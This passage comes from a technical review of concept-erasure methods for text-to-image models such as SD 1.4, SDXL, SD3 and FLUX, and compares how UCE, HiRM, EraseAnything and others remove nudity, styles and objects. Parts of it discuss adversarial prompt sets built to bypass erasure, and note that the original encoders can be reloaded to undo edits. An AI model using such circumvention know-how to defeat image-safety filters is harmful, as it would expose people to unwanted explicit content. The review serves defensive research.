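The first sum is zero if "Van Gogh" now produces the key or value that "art" used to produce. The second is zero if Monet, Rembrandt and Warhol produce the same ones as before. The whole expression is quadratic in W, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

Σᵢ (W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ\*) cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ (W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ) pⱼᵀ = 0

Solving for W gives

W = W₀ (Σᵢ cᵢ\* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ) N⁻¹, where N = Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ

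The software evaluates this formula once for each key and value matrix. It needs no images, and the developers advertise that it runs in under a second on SDXL and FLUX.

N has an inverse only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which has 768 dimensions in SD 1.x, and the vectors for five artists can't span it. UCE's loss therefore has a third term, which, according to *Empty SPACE* (2026), guarantees the inverse and also helps with preservation. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adding the coordinate axes to the preserved list. Preserving every axis penalises any change to W, including the changes needed for erasure.

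RECE repeats the UCE edit, each time finding text vectors that still produce the concept and adding them to the list to erase. MACE trains a LoRA for each concept and then merges the LoRAs in closed form, which helps explain why researchers disagree on whether to call it closed-form or adapter-based.

### Damage to a direction nobody listed

A text space with two dimensions is enough to show the side effects. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that the layer passes every vector through unchanged. Suppose the user erases c = (1, 0) by sending it to zero and preserves p = (0.6, 0.8). These two vectors span the plane, so N has an inverse without the third term. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix,

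N = ccᵀ + ppᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

N⁻¹ = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]

W = ppᵀN⁻¹ = [0, 0.75; 0, 1]

This W sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the edit meets both requirements exactly. But it also sends (0, 1), which is on neither list, to (0.75, 1). The result is 25% longer than the original vector and rotated by 37 degrees, so it points in the same direction as the preserved vector.

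The damage grows when the preserved concept is closer to the erased one. With p = (0.96, 0.28), the edit would send (0, 1) to (3.43, 1). Adding (0, 1) to the preserved list doesn't solve the problem, because a two-dimensional matrix can't meet three conflicting requirements. In the original example, the best compromise is W = [0.18, 0.24; 0, 1], which leaves 18% of the erased vector, still moves (0, 1) to (0.24, 1), and shifts (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8).

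Zhang and colleagues derive the general rule. For a single erased concept, the edit adds W₀(c\* − c)cᵀN⁻¹ to the matrix. The output for any other vector x therefore moves along the same line as the output for c, and the ratio of the two movements is

cᵀN⁻¹x / cᵀN⁻¹c

In the first example, this is 0 for the preserved vector and −0.75 for (0, 1), so (0, 1) moves three-quarters as far as the erased vector, in the opposite direction.

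In Zhang and colleagues' own method, double projections, one projection limits changes to W to those that have no effect on the listed preserved vectors. Among those, the method uses the smallest change that brings the erased concept as close as possible to its substitute. The other projection produces the substitute by finding the part of the erased concept that lies within a set of safe concepts, though in most of their experiments they picked one word instead.

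In the two-dimensional example, double projections gives the same matrix as UCE, so it does the same damage to (0, 1). The methods differ when UCE cannot satisfy all its terms at once. With ten concepts in 768 dimensions, an edit can normally meet every listed requirement exactly, but UCE probably misses some because its third term also penalizes changes to all the unlisted directions. Double projections permits no change at all if the preserved list grows until it spans the whole space. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the main directions of a long list.

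### Fixed and changing text vectors

The edit works only if the vector for "Van Gogh" is the same when the model runs as when the developer solved the equation. A U-Net comes close to meeting this condition because its cross-attention layers all receive the same fixed encoding of the prompt. A single list of vectors therefore works for the whole network at every denoising step.

CLIP gives "church" a slightly different vector in each prompt because it adds information about each token's position and mixes the tokens through its attention layers. Zhang and colleagues think this is why double projections still damages preserved concepts somewhat on SD 1.4, despite a mathematical guarantee that it won't.

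Joint attention makes the vectors much less predictable, because each block updates the text tokens. After the first block, the vector for "church" depends on the starting noise, the time step and the picture so far. A developer editing the key and value matrices in the tenth block therefore has no single vector to put into the equation. They could run the model on many prompts and average the vectors, but the edit would no longer be calculated from text alone, and the average might fit individual pictures badly.

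Some training-free methods don't need a known text vector. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) generates images from pairs of prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table". It scores each weight by how much more it contributes when the golf ball is present, then removes the highest-scoring weights, except those that respond to most of the concepts being removed. This removes less than 0.3% of the weights in total. The method could in principle work with joint attention, but the paper uses SD 1.4, SD 1.5 and SDXL, which all have U-Nets.

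Like SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX also receive a pooled vector outside the attention layers. In SD3.5 and FLUX, a small network processes this vector, and the network's output adjusts layers throughout the denoiser. Kumar and colleagues found that their own eraser had to change this route too. An edit that changes only keys and values leaves the route unchanged, even on SDXL.

### Where to make the edit in FLUX

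One option is to edit the weights where text first enters the denoiser. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) does this with its own closed-form method. It changes the key and value matrices in a U-Net, but in many diffusion transformers it changes a projection layer that processes the text vectors before the first block. The denoiser hasn't altered the text vectors at that point, so the inputs to the closed-form equation are still known.

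For FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited an earlier part of the model, the embedding layers of the text encoders. These layers give each token its initial vector, before the encoder adds position or context, so "church" has the same vector in every prompt. This makes preservation more exact, but their FLUX experiment left the denoiser unchanged, so anyone with the weights could undo the erasure by loading the original text encoders.

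Kumar and colleagues say their version of UCE edits keys and values "in all cross-attention layers", including in SD3.5 and FLUX. Neither model has separate cross-attention layers, so they presumably mean the matrices that process text tokens in joint attention. In FLUX's later blocks, those matrices also process image tokens. UCE's preserved list contains only text vectors, so an edit in these blocks could change how the model processes the image, and only the third term would limit the damage.

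They were more careful with LOCOEDIT, a related closed-form method that edits only the layers that most influence a concept. Its usual way of finding those layers assumes fixed text vectors, so for SD3.5 and FLUX they instead disabled the keys and values in three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the CLIP score fell. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX. UCE's equation also assumes fixed text vectors, but they describe no similar change to it.

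Some evidence suggests that values are still worth editing in joint attention. In a demonstration on FLUX, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) shows that swapping the value sequences for "cat" and "dog" changes which animal appears, while swapping the keys has little effect. However, the swapped values are computed for a particular picture, so they don't provide the fixed vector that UCE needs.

UCE's code includes one script for both SD 1.4 and SDXL and a separate one for FLUX. The instructions describe FLUX support as experimental and don't specify which layers the script edits. A result for "UCE on FLUX" could therefore come from editing either the text encoders or the denoiser.

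### UCE and double projections on FLUX

Zhang and colleagues erased ten ImageNet objects, one at a time, and used a standard image classifier to check whether the object still appeared. The table gives the percentage of images in which it did.

| Erased object | UCE, SD 1.4 | Double projections, SD 1.4 | UCE, FLUX | Double projections, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
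| Chain saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Church | 4 | 4 | 63 | 12 |
| Gas pump | 6 | 2 | 73 | 0 |
| Tench | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| English springer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Golf ball | 56 | 0 | 76 | 1 |
| Parachute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French horn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 0.8 | 23.9 | 1.3 |

Before erasure, the average was 85.9% on SD 1.4 and 90.6% on FLUX, so the starting rates don't explain the difference. UCE removed five of the ten objects from FLUX completely but left most of the churches, gas pumps and golf balls. It lowered the classifier's accuracy on the nine objects not being erased by an average of only 2.2 percentage points on FLUX, compared with 6.7 on SD 1.4. Double projections lowered it by 0.6 points on FLUX and 2.4 on SD 1.4.

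UCE's compromise may have left the vector for "church" somewhere between its original position and that of its substitute. This seems more likely than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that UCE's linear edit may not fully capture "the flow field's geometric structure". Their own results make that unlikely, because double projections is also a linear edit and it removed every gas pump. They applied both methods in the text encoders, before the denoiser runs.

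For two-word names, the cause may be simpler. UCE's official code edits only the last token of a name. Zhang and colleagues found that this explained why SD 1.4 still drew golf balls after the edit. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" gives "golf sphere", which the model still draws as a golf ball. Editing every token lowered the share of images still showing one object from 12% to 2%. They name the object as golf ball, but the 12% matches cassette player in their results. If they used the same code on FLUX, editing only the last token could also explain the gas pumps, since their substitute was "dispenser" and a gas dispenser is a gas pump.

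This can't explain the church results, but the two may not come from the same test. Zhang and colleagues list "temple" as the substitute for "church" but used "factory" on FLUX. The choice of substitute matters, because double projections left 12% of churches with "factory" alone and 3% with "tower" and "factory" together.

Results for single objects also vary between nearly identical models. UCE left 12% of cassette players on SD 1.4 and 41% on SD 1.5. The gaps between SD 1.4 and FLUX are larger, at 59 points for church and 67 for gas pump, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference. But the comparison covers only ten objects, and the two tests edited different layers and used at least one different substitute, so the rise in the mean from 7.8% to 23.9% isn't a reliable measure of how much worse UCE works on FLUX.

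Zhang and colleagues also looked for damage to objects outside the original ten. After they erased "cassette player" from FLUX with UCE, average accuracy on seven other ImageNet classes fell from 82.9% to 78.4%. With double projections it fell to 82.4%. Accuracy on volleyballs, which have no obvious connection with cassette players, fell the most, from 39% to 26% with UCE and to 35% with double projections. This could be the kind of damage in the two-dimensional example, where an unlisted vector moved. That is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues present the test as going beyond the preserved list but also say that one of the seven classes, loudspeaker, is on it.

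### Are closed-form edits independent of architecture?

Kumar and colleagues call UCE "architecture-agnostic", but Fan and colleagues list it among the methods that have problems on FLUX. Kumar and colleagues' tests help to settle this because they include Infinity, which predicts an image piece by piece, from coarse to fine, rather than by diffusion. Like SD 1.x, Infinity encodes the prompt once, and its cross-attention layers use that fixed encoding throughout. If fixed text vectors were all that mattered, UCE should work better on Infinity than on SD3.5 or FLUX.

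They erased objects and artistic styles, then used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to identify what each picture showed. The next table gives the percentage of images in which LLaVA did not find the named concept, before and after UCE. The "before" figures are 100 minus LLaVA's accuracy on the unaltered model. The last column gives LLaVA's accuracy on other objects after UCE erased one. On the unaltered models, that accuracy was between 94% and 97%.

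| Model | Text vectors | Objects not found, before → after | Styles not found, before → after | Accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Change in every block | 5.7 → 84.5 | 37.9 → 61.8 | 82.2 |
| FLUX | Change in every block | 4.7 → 87.5 | 68.2 → 67.4 | 82.3 |
| Infinity-2B | Fixed | 4.4 → 72.5 | 61.2 → 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Infinity-8B | Fixed | 3.6 → 75.4 | 36.8 → 76.8 | 69.4 |

The prediction fails for objects. UCE removed more from SD3.5 and FLUX than from either version of Infinity, and did less damage. Text vectors that change make the equation harder to justify, but they evidently don't stop the edit from working. Perhaps the early blocks change the text too little to matter, or an object's vectors stay similar enough from picture to picture.

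For styles, by contrast, UCE had its largest effect on Infinity-8B and no measurable effect on FLUX, where LLaVA failed to find the style in 68.2% of images before erasure and 67.4% after. Kumar and colleagues report the second figure as UCE's "unlearning accuracy" on FLUX. Because unaltered FLUX rarely produces a style that LLaVA can recognise, this figure does not mean that UCE removed two-thirds of the styles.

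UCE was more clearly successful at removing nudity. On the I2P prompts, it reduced NudeNet detections on FLUX from 605 to 173, or by 71%, compared with 16% for the port of ESD. Image quality suffered, with FID rising from 21.3 to 30.7. When Kumar and colleagues erased objects one after another, UCE's combined score for erasure and preservation on FLUX had fallen by around 15 to 20 points by the tenth object. Each new edit starts from the matrix that the last one produced, so errors build up. Solving for all ten concepts together avoids some of this, but the developer has to know the whole list in advance.

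The edit is therefore independent of the training objective, as claimed, because the objective does not appear in the equation. The same algebra applies to any linear layer with known inputs. But developers still have to find a layer where the edit removes the concept, and results on FLUX so far vary widely between objects, styles and nudity.

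## The change of text encoder from CLIP to T5

Some erasure methods change the text encoder or the vectors it produces, so they do not require finding a suitable layer in the denoiser. FLUX.1 contains the same CLIP ViT-L/14 as SD 1.x, which should make these methods among the easiest to transfer, but it uses only one CLIP vector per prompt and gets the rest of its text input from T5.

### What the two encoders return

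CLIP matches captions with pictures using a single vector for each caption, which it takes from the end-of-text token. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), training therefore concentrates the prompt's meaning in this vector and shapes the other tokens' vectors only indirectly. SD 1.x, however, uses all 77 vectors.

*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that T5 treats every task, such as translation or summarisation, as turning one text into another. T5 gives FLUX a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. T5's text-only training doesn't connect the vector for "church" with what a church looks like, so the image model has to learn that connection during its own training.

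SDXL has two CLIP-type encoders and no T5. Only 768 of the 2,048 numbers in each token's vector come from the encoder used in SD 1.x, so editing that encoder alone would leave 62.5% of the vector unchanged. *FullFlow* (2026) describes T5's sequence as the main text input in FLUX.1, with CLIP supplying only the pooled vector.

In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the pooled CLIP vector by setting it to zero in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. On 10-token prompts, this lowered the CLIP score from 30.1 to 29.0, almost as much as removing T5 did (28.9). On 77-token prompts, it lowered the score only from 33.1 to 32.8, while removing T5 lowered it to 30.7. The vector had no effect in FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing model. At least for long prompts, T5 seems to determine both what to draw and how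 to draw it, whereas *oboro* (2025) assigns the first role to CLIP and only the second to T5.

### Finding related words

A developer who wants to erase the concept "church" may need a harmless substitute, synonyms to erase with it, and related concepts to protect. On SD 1.x, software can suggest candidates for all three by comparing CLIP vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

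*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this measure to choose concepts to protect. It searches a large pool of concepts, such as Wikipedia article titles, for those whose vectors are most similar to the target's. It then drops abstract concepts, generates ten images of each remaining one, and reranks the concepts by how closely their images resemble the target's.

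Checking the images makes sense, because CLIP similarity is an imperfect guide to meaning. *CRCE* (2025) cites studies in which it disagreed with human judgements, and therefore specifies which concepts to erase together and which to keep. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) looked for synonyms with ChatGPT, a thesaurus and Google image search, and kept a word only if an image classifier recognised the target in pictures that the original model made from it. "Chapel" and "cathedral" passed as synonyms for "church", but "golf ball" and "chain saw" had no good synonyms. Researchers were therefore already using tools other than the text encoder before they had to deal with T5.

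Fan and colleagues tested whether T5 could find related words for FLUX. They compared T5's vector for "nude" with the vectors for its whole vocabulary of more than 30,000 words. The three closest words included "lean" and "deer". The chatbots GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Kimi all suggested "naked" and "unclothed". For EraseAnything++, Fan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o choose unrelated concepts to protect and took synonyms from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit.

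### Single words and whole prompts

The vocabulary test is weak evidence that T5 is worse than CLIP at finding related words. Fan and colleagues report results for only one target word, and they don't report what CLIP would have chosen from the same list. A single word is also an unusual input for T5, which was trained on running text. T5's training doesn't explicitly reward a small angle between matching vectors, as CLIP's does, so there is no particular reason to expect its vectors for two isolated synonyms to be close together.

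T5 gives more sensible results for whole prompts. Wang and colleagues took the T5 encoder from FLUX.1 schnell, averaged its token vectors over each prompt, and compared the averages across concepts. Puppy came closest to dog, kitten to cat, pony to horse and palace to castle. This test was much easier, though, because each target had only thirteen candidates, ten of them chosen as plausible relatives.

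Wang and colleagues also estimated their overlap coefficient, κ, from the text vectors. It was 0 for all five concepts with T5, but 1 for nine out of ten with SDXL's CLIP encoding. ESD still damaged neighbouring concepts far more on FLUX than on SDXL, so even if T5 separates concepts cleanly, as the zeros might suggest, that separation evidently didn't protect them. The zeros may also be partly an artefact of the estimate's distance limit, because even the closest concepts in T5's final output were 1.61 to 2.97 times as far apart as the limit allows.

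T5 encodes the information that an erasure method needs, regardless of the angles between its vectors. In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) trained a small classifier on 1,000 pairs of prompts, one with nudity and one without, and tested it on more than 3,000 nudity prompts from published benchmarks. It detected 99.71% of them from T5's vectors and 99.22% from CLIP's. It also wrongly flagged 11.32% of ordinary captions with T5, compared with 7.18% with CLIP.

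### Removing a concept word by word

SAFREE, a run-time method, depends on the unwanted meaning being in particular words. It flags the tokens whose vectors are close to an unwanted concept and removes the part of each flagged vector that points towards that concept. In CLIP, a word's vector can take in information only from earlier words, but in T5 it can also take in information from later ones. In a prompt that begins "A woman naked", T5's vector for "woman" therefore contains some of the meaning of "naked", but SAFREE does not change it because "woman" looks harmless. When Nguyen and Patel applied SAFREE's removal step to every token, it still removed only part of the concept.

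On the I2P prompts, SAFREE reduced the share of images with nudity from 36.4% to 12.4% on SD 1.4, but only from 38.6% to 37.8% on FLUX.1 dev. Nguyen and Patel attribute the failure to T5, but their results suggest that the lack of negative prompting also contributed. Negative prompting, which SAFREE can use, steers the image away from a list of words through classifier-free guidance. On SD3, SAFREE cut the share from 31.9% to 16.4% with negative prompting, but only to 30.0% without it. FLUX.1 dev has guidance built in and doesn't normally offer negative prompting. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from T5 without an SD 1.4 test that also leaves out negative prompting.

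Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, also argue that T5 spreads a concept over the whole prompt. They correct the denoiser's predicted velocity rather than the text vectors. But changing the text vectors can still work well. Nguyen and Patel's own method, CGCE, adjusts T5's vectors until their classifier no longer detects the concept. It reduced the share of I2P images with nudity on FLUX from 38.6% to 8.1%. T5 seems to be much less of a problem for methods that work on the whole prompt than for those that treat words separately.

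### The cost of a larger encoding

In SD 1.x, CLIP encodes a prompt as 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. With 256 tokens, T5 encodes it as 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 numbers, about 18 times as many. FLUX accepts up to 512 tokens, which would make T5's encoding about 35 times as large as CLIP's.

Fan and colleagues say some searches take too much computation at this size. Their example is EAP, a retraining method that searches for the concepts an erasure would harm most, to protect them. It repeats the search as the model changes, because the most vulnerable concepts may change too.

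However, the 18-fold increase in numbers doesn't necessarily increase the work by as much, because a short prompt fills only a few of T5's 256 positions, and a search through a fixed list of words takes the same number of trials however long the vectors are. The denoiser probably accounts for more of the extra computation, since it is far larger in FLUX and the software has to run it to measure how much an erasure harms a concept. A language model can suggest a shorter list of concepts to test, but the software still has to run the denoiser to find which of them a particular edit damages.

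### Moving an edited CLIP into FLUX

A developer can edit the shared CLIP encoder once and load the edited copy into both SD 1.x and FLUX.1. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tried this with their own method, HiRM, and an older one, Diff-QuickFix (Diff-Q).

Both methods build on evidence that information about visual attributes, such as an artist's style, is concentrated in CLIP's first block. Diff-Q solves an equation for one matrix in that block so that, for example, "Van Gogh" produces roughly what "painting" used to. HiRM also changes only the first block, but its loss depends on what comes out of the last one. For a prompt that names the unwanted concept, training minimises

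(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c r̂ₜ‖²

where hₜ is the last block's output for token t, T is the number of tokens, r̂ₜ is a random direction and c sets the length of the target vector. Another version replaces the random target with the output for a harmless concept, but Lee and colleagues used the random version on FLUX.

They measured the loss at the last block because the first block's output contains basic features that many concepts share. When they pushed the first block's output towards random directions instead, Stable Diffusion produced almost no nudity, but its CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.187.

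The next table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell are published sets of adversarial prompts. The Ring-A-Bell figures are averages over three prompt lengths.

| Model | Edit to CLIP | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | None | 17.8 | 67.9 | 93.7 |
| SD 1.4 | HiRM | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| SD 1.4 | Diff-Q | 2.0 | 21.2 | 5.3 |
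| FLUX.1 dev | None | 4.5 | 25.4 | 87.7 |
| FLUX.1 dev | HiRM | 3.2 | 9.7 | 40.4 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Diff-Q | 4.4 | 12.2 | 57.9 |

On the I2P prompts, HiRM removed 95% of the nudity in SD 1.4's images and 28% in FLUX's. Diff-Q removed 89% on SD 1.4 and about 1% on FLUX. Lee and colleagues emphasise that HiRM roughly halved the nudity from Ring-A-Bell prompts on FLUX without training on that model, and kept the CLIP score on ordinary prompts at 0.308. This result is useful for a method that only replaces one file, but the erasure is far weaker than on SD 1.4.

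The ranking of methods also changed. On the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts, nudity appeared in none of SD 1.4's images with HiRM, 49.5% with CA, which retrains the denoiser to produce a more general category, and 74.7% with ESD. On FLUX, it appeared in 44.2% with HiRM, 6.3% with CA, and 32.6% with ESD. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Lee and colleagues trained CA and ESD on FLUX itself. Still, a developer who chose HiRM based on the SD 1.4 results would have picked the least effective of the three for FLUX.

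It's a little surprising that HiRM had such a large effect on long prompts, given that removing CLIP's vector hardly changed FLUX schnell's pictures in Starodubcev and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that a wrong vector affects the picture more than a missing one. They also found that pushing the pooled vector in a chosen direction could change a person's hair length or the style of a car. A second possible reason is that CLIP may encode more of the harmful meaning than T5 does when hostile prompts were written for CLIP, which would make CLIP's vector unusually important for those prompts. This would also explain why HiRM had less effect on I2P, where the prompts come from ordinary users.

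Editing CLIP does not change T5's encoding of the prompt. At 256 tokens, CLIP's vector makes up less than 0.1% of the numbers that FLUX receives about the text. The denoiser also keeps everything it learned about the concept, and anyone with the weights can reload the original CLIP. The edit works better when combined with other methods. When Lee and colleagues added HiRM to ESD on FLUX, the average for Ring-A-Bell fell from 35.8% with ESD alone to 8.1%. Adding HiRM to EraseAnything lowered the average from 26.7% to 2.5%.

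Retraining more of the text side should help too. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder against a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish prompts containing the concept from similar prompts without it. The encoder is trained to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable, while a second loss keeps the encodings of the harmless prompts close to the originals. On SD3.5 Large, which uses both CLIP and T5, this reduced the average success rate of three sets of hostile prompts from 42.8% to 7.5%, though the CLIP score also fell from 32.3 to 31.1. The edited encoders also lowered all three success rates when used in FLUX.1 dev without further training.

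### Hostile prompts designed around CLIP

Researchers developed many of the standard hostile prompts for models that use CLIP. A prompt that exploits a weakness in CLIP may have little effect on a model that gets most of its text information from T5, so the success rate can be low on a new model even before anyone applies an erasure method. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, the three sets of hostile prompts succeeded 92.6% of the time on unaltered SD 1.4 but only 42.8% on unaltered SD3.5 Large.

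A lower rate could also mean that the new model produces less nudity. In Lee and colleagues' results, the rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts fell from 67.9% on SD 1.4 to 25.4% on FLUX, but the rate for I2P's ordinary prompts fell proportionally more, from 17.8% to 4.5%. Nguyen and Patel's results for SD3 are better evidence that the test itself failed. Unaltered SD3 produced nudity from I2P prompts nearly as often as SD 1.4 did (31.9% against 36.4%), while the rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts fell from 63.6% to 25.2%. In the same study, however, Ring-A-Bell prompts still worked on the newer model, succeeding 97.2% of the time on both unaltered SD 1.4 and unaltered FLUX.

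A low attack success rate on FLUX can make an erasure look much stronger than it is. After HiRM, MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded at similar rates on SD 1.4 (8.0%) and FLUX (9.7%), but HiRM had cut the rate from the unaltered model's level by 88% on SD 1.4 and by only 62% on FLUX. About three-quarters of the prompts had already failed on unaltered FLUX, so their failure after the edit is no evidence that the erasure works. A useful test for FLUX needs prompts that succeed on the unaltered model.

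## Methods designed for flow-matching transformers

Several teams have designed erasure methods for FLUX or SD3 instead of porting them from SD 1.x. Gao and colleagues presented EraseAnything as the first of these at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Fan and colleagues extended it in EraseAnything++ in March 2026. The new methods remove much unwanted content from FLUX. But most of their developers tested them on only one or two backbones, so whether they carry over to other models is as uncertain as it was for the older methods.

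### How EraseAnything removes a concept

EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA with two groups of losses, one for erasure and one for preservation. The first erasure loss is the velocity version of ESD's, with η set to 2. The second penalizes attention to the target word, such as "nude". FLUX's joint attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and the penalty is the sum of all the weights on the target word. Training therefore reduces the word's influence on other tokens.

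Fan and colleagues train with the penalty because a simpler method, setting those columns to zero whenever the model makes an image, worked for simple prompts but failed when the prompt misspelled the word. They also shuffle the words in the training prompts so that the network doesn't merely learn to ignore one position. The penalty covers only the named word, but T5 puts some of that word's meaning into the vectors of other words, so the velocity loss probably has to suppress what the penalty misses.

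The first preservation loss keeps the velocity predictions for other concepts close to the original model's. After erasing "nude", for example, the model should still be able to draw a girl. The second compares attention features from early in generation. Let F be the features for the target word, F_syn those for a synonym, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ those for three unrelated concepts. The aim is to make F more like the unrelated concepts and less like the synonym. The printed loss is

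log [Σᵢ exp(F·Fᵢ / τ) / exp(F·F_syn / τ)]

where τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates similar features from dissimilar ones. Minimising this would do the opposite of what Fan and colleagues want, because the expression gets smaller as F moves towards the synonym. The fraction is presumably upside down in print.

The paper classifies this as a preservation loss, but it also affects erasure. Removing the synonyms raised NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts from 182 to 251. Removing the unrelated concepts instead hardly changed the count (181) but worsened FID from 21.7 to 23.1.

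### Balancing erasure and preservation

The two groups of losses often pull the weights in different directions. EraseAnything handles this with bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. In EraseAnything++, each training step instead aims to reduce the erasure loss as much as possible without raising the preservation loss faster than a tolerance δ.

Let gₑ and gₚ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. Training for erasure alone would subtract a small multiple of gₑ from the weights. EraseAnything++ aims to subtract a small multiple of

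d = gₑ + λgₚ, where λ = max(0, −(gₑ·gₚ + δ) / ‖gₚ‖²)

If the gradients agree, or conflict only slightly, λ is zero and the preservation loss does not affect the step. Suppose that gₑ = (1, 0), gₚ = (−0.6, 0.8) and δ = 0.05. A pure erasure step would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 0.6. The formula gives λ = 0.55 and d = (0.67, 0.44). This direction raises the preservation loss at a rate of 0.05 and still lowers the erasure loss 67% as fast as the pure erasure step would.

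Calculating both gradients separately would double the computation, so the software estimates λ during training. It raises λ after a step in which the preservation loss grew faster than the tolerance, and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. With Fan and colleagues' settings, the preservation loss should rise by no more than about 0.05 over 1,000 steps. This is only a rough limit, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

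To test the balancing rule, they erased 50 celebrities from FLUX.1 dev and tried to preserve 50 others. With the rule adjusting λ, the CLIP score was 20.1 for the erased celebrities, where lower is better, and 28.2 for the preserved ones. With λ fixed at 0.1, the scores were 18.5 and 22.5, so the erasure did much more damage to the preserved celebrities. With λ fixed at 10, they were 28.6 and 28.9, so the erasure removed very little. The adjustable λ gave a better balance than either fixed value, but both are extreme, and a fixed λ of around 1 would have been a harder test.

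### EraseAnything against older methods

Fan and colleagues also ported older methods to FLUX.1 dev and counted NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts. On the unaltered model, 62% of the detections are of armpits, bellies and feet, which aren't nudity in the usual sense, so the third column below counts only female breasts, genitals and buttocks.

| Method | All detections | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | FID |
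|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 200 | 21.3 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 175 | 23.1 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 | 22.5 |
| MACE | 256 | 94 | 24.2 |
| SalUn | 208 | 49 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 60 | 22.4 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 59 | 21.8 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 | 21.7 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 | 30.7 |

The table also shows that ESD's poor result on FLUX is due in good part to the choice of weights. The port that left 506 detections was ESD-x, the version meant for cross-attention layers. The ESD-u port left 312, a reduction of 48%.

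EraseAnything++ left the fewest detections of the more explicit kind and did little damage to ordinary images. But its lead over SalUn and the first EraseAnything is small, and counts this size can easily differ by 10 or 20 by chance. Fan and colleagues also write that attacks succeeded least often against EraseAnything++ in all four of their tests, but their figures show this for only one. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, for instance, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time against EraseAnything++ and 11.0% of the time against ESD-x.

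EraseAnything did worse when other teams tested it. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) erased twelve ImageNet objects from FLUX.1 dev, one at a time, and made 20 images of each. The unaltered model produced a recognisable object in 88.3% of images. EraseAnything lowered this to 28.8%, ESD to 26.3%, and the retraining method CA to 4.2%. When EraseAnything was used to erase churches, they appeared in 80% of images, up from 70%.

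For nudity, *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested the model that EraseAnything's developers released. With that model, the share of unsafe images on 931 I2P prompts fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

In the most surprising comparison, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects from SD3 Medium (*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*). They ran EraseAnything's released code and wrote their own ports of SalUn, ESD and UCE. The averages over the six concepts were as follows.

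| Method on SD3 | Erasure accuracy (%) | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 35.1 | 25.4 |
| HiRM | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| EraseAnything | 61.5 | 25.1 |
| EraseAnything++ | 62.6 | 24.5 |
| SalUn | 92.8 | 25.8 |
| ESD | 95.8 | 21.4 |

The first row isn't zero because SD3 often failed to produce a detectable concept even before erasure. EraseAnything++ removed the concept from about 45% of the images that would have shown it, and SalUn from about 89%. SalUn finds the weights that matter most for a concept and retrains only those. Li and colleagues list it with results only on SD 1.x. ESD erased slightly more than SalUn but sometimes badly damaged ordinary images. After it erased Van Gogh's style, the CLIP score was only 14.5.

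The test may be somewhat unfair to EraseAnything, whose settings Fan and colleagues chose for FLUX. The two versions also gave erratic results for single concepts, such as 98% on Van Gogh for the first and only 46.5% for the second. But SD3 is also a flow-matching transformer with joint attention and T5, so designing for those features should have given the method an advantage there, though it evidently wasn't enough.

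### Correcting the velocity during generation

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) needs no training. At each step, the software asks the model for three velocities from the same noisy latent: one for the user's prompt, one for the unwanted concept and one for a safe alternative, called the anchor. "Dressed" is the anchor for nudity, for example, and "building" is the anchor for "church". In DVE's formulas, velocities point from noise towards the image, which reverses the sign used so far. The difference

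Δ = v(anchor) − v(concept)

points away from the unwanted concept, and the score

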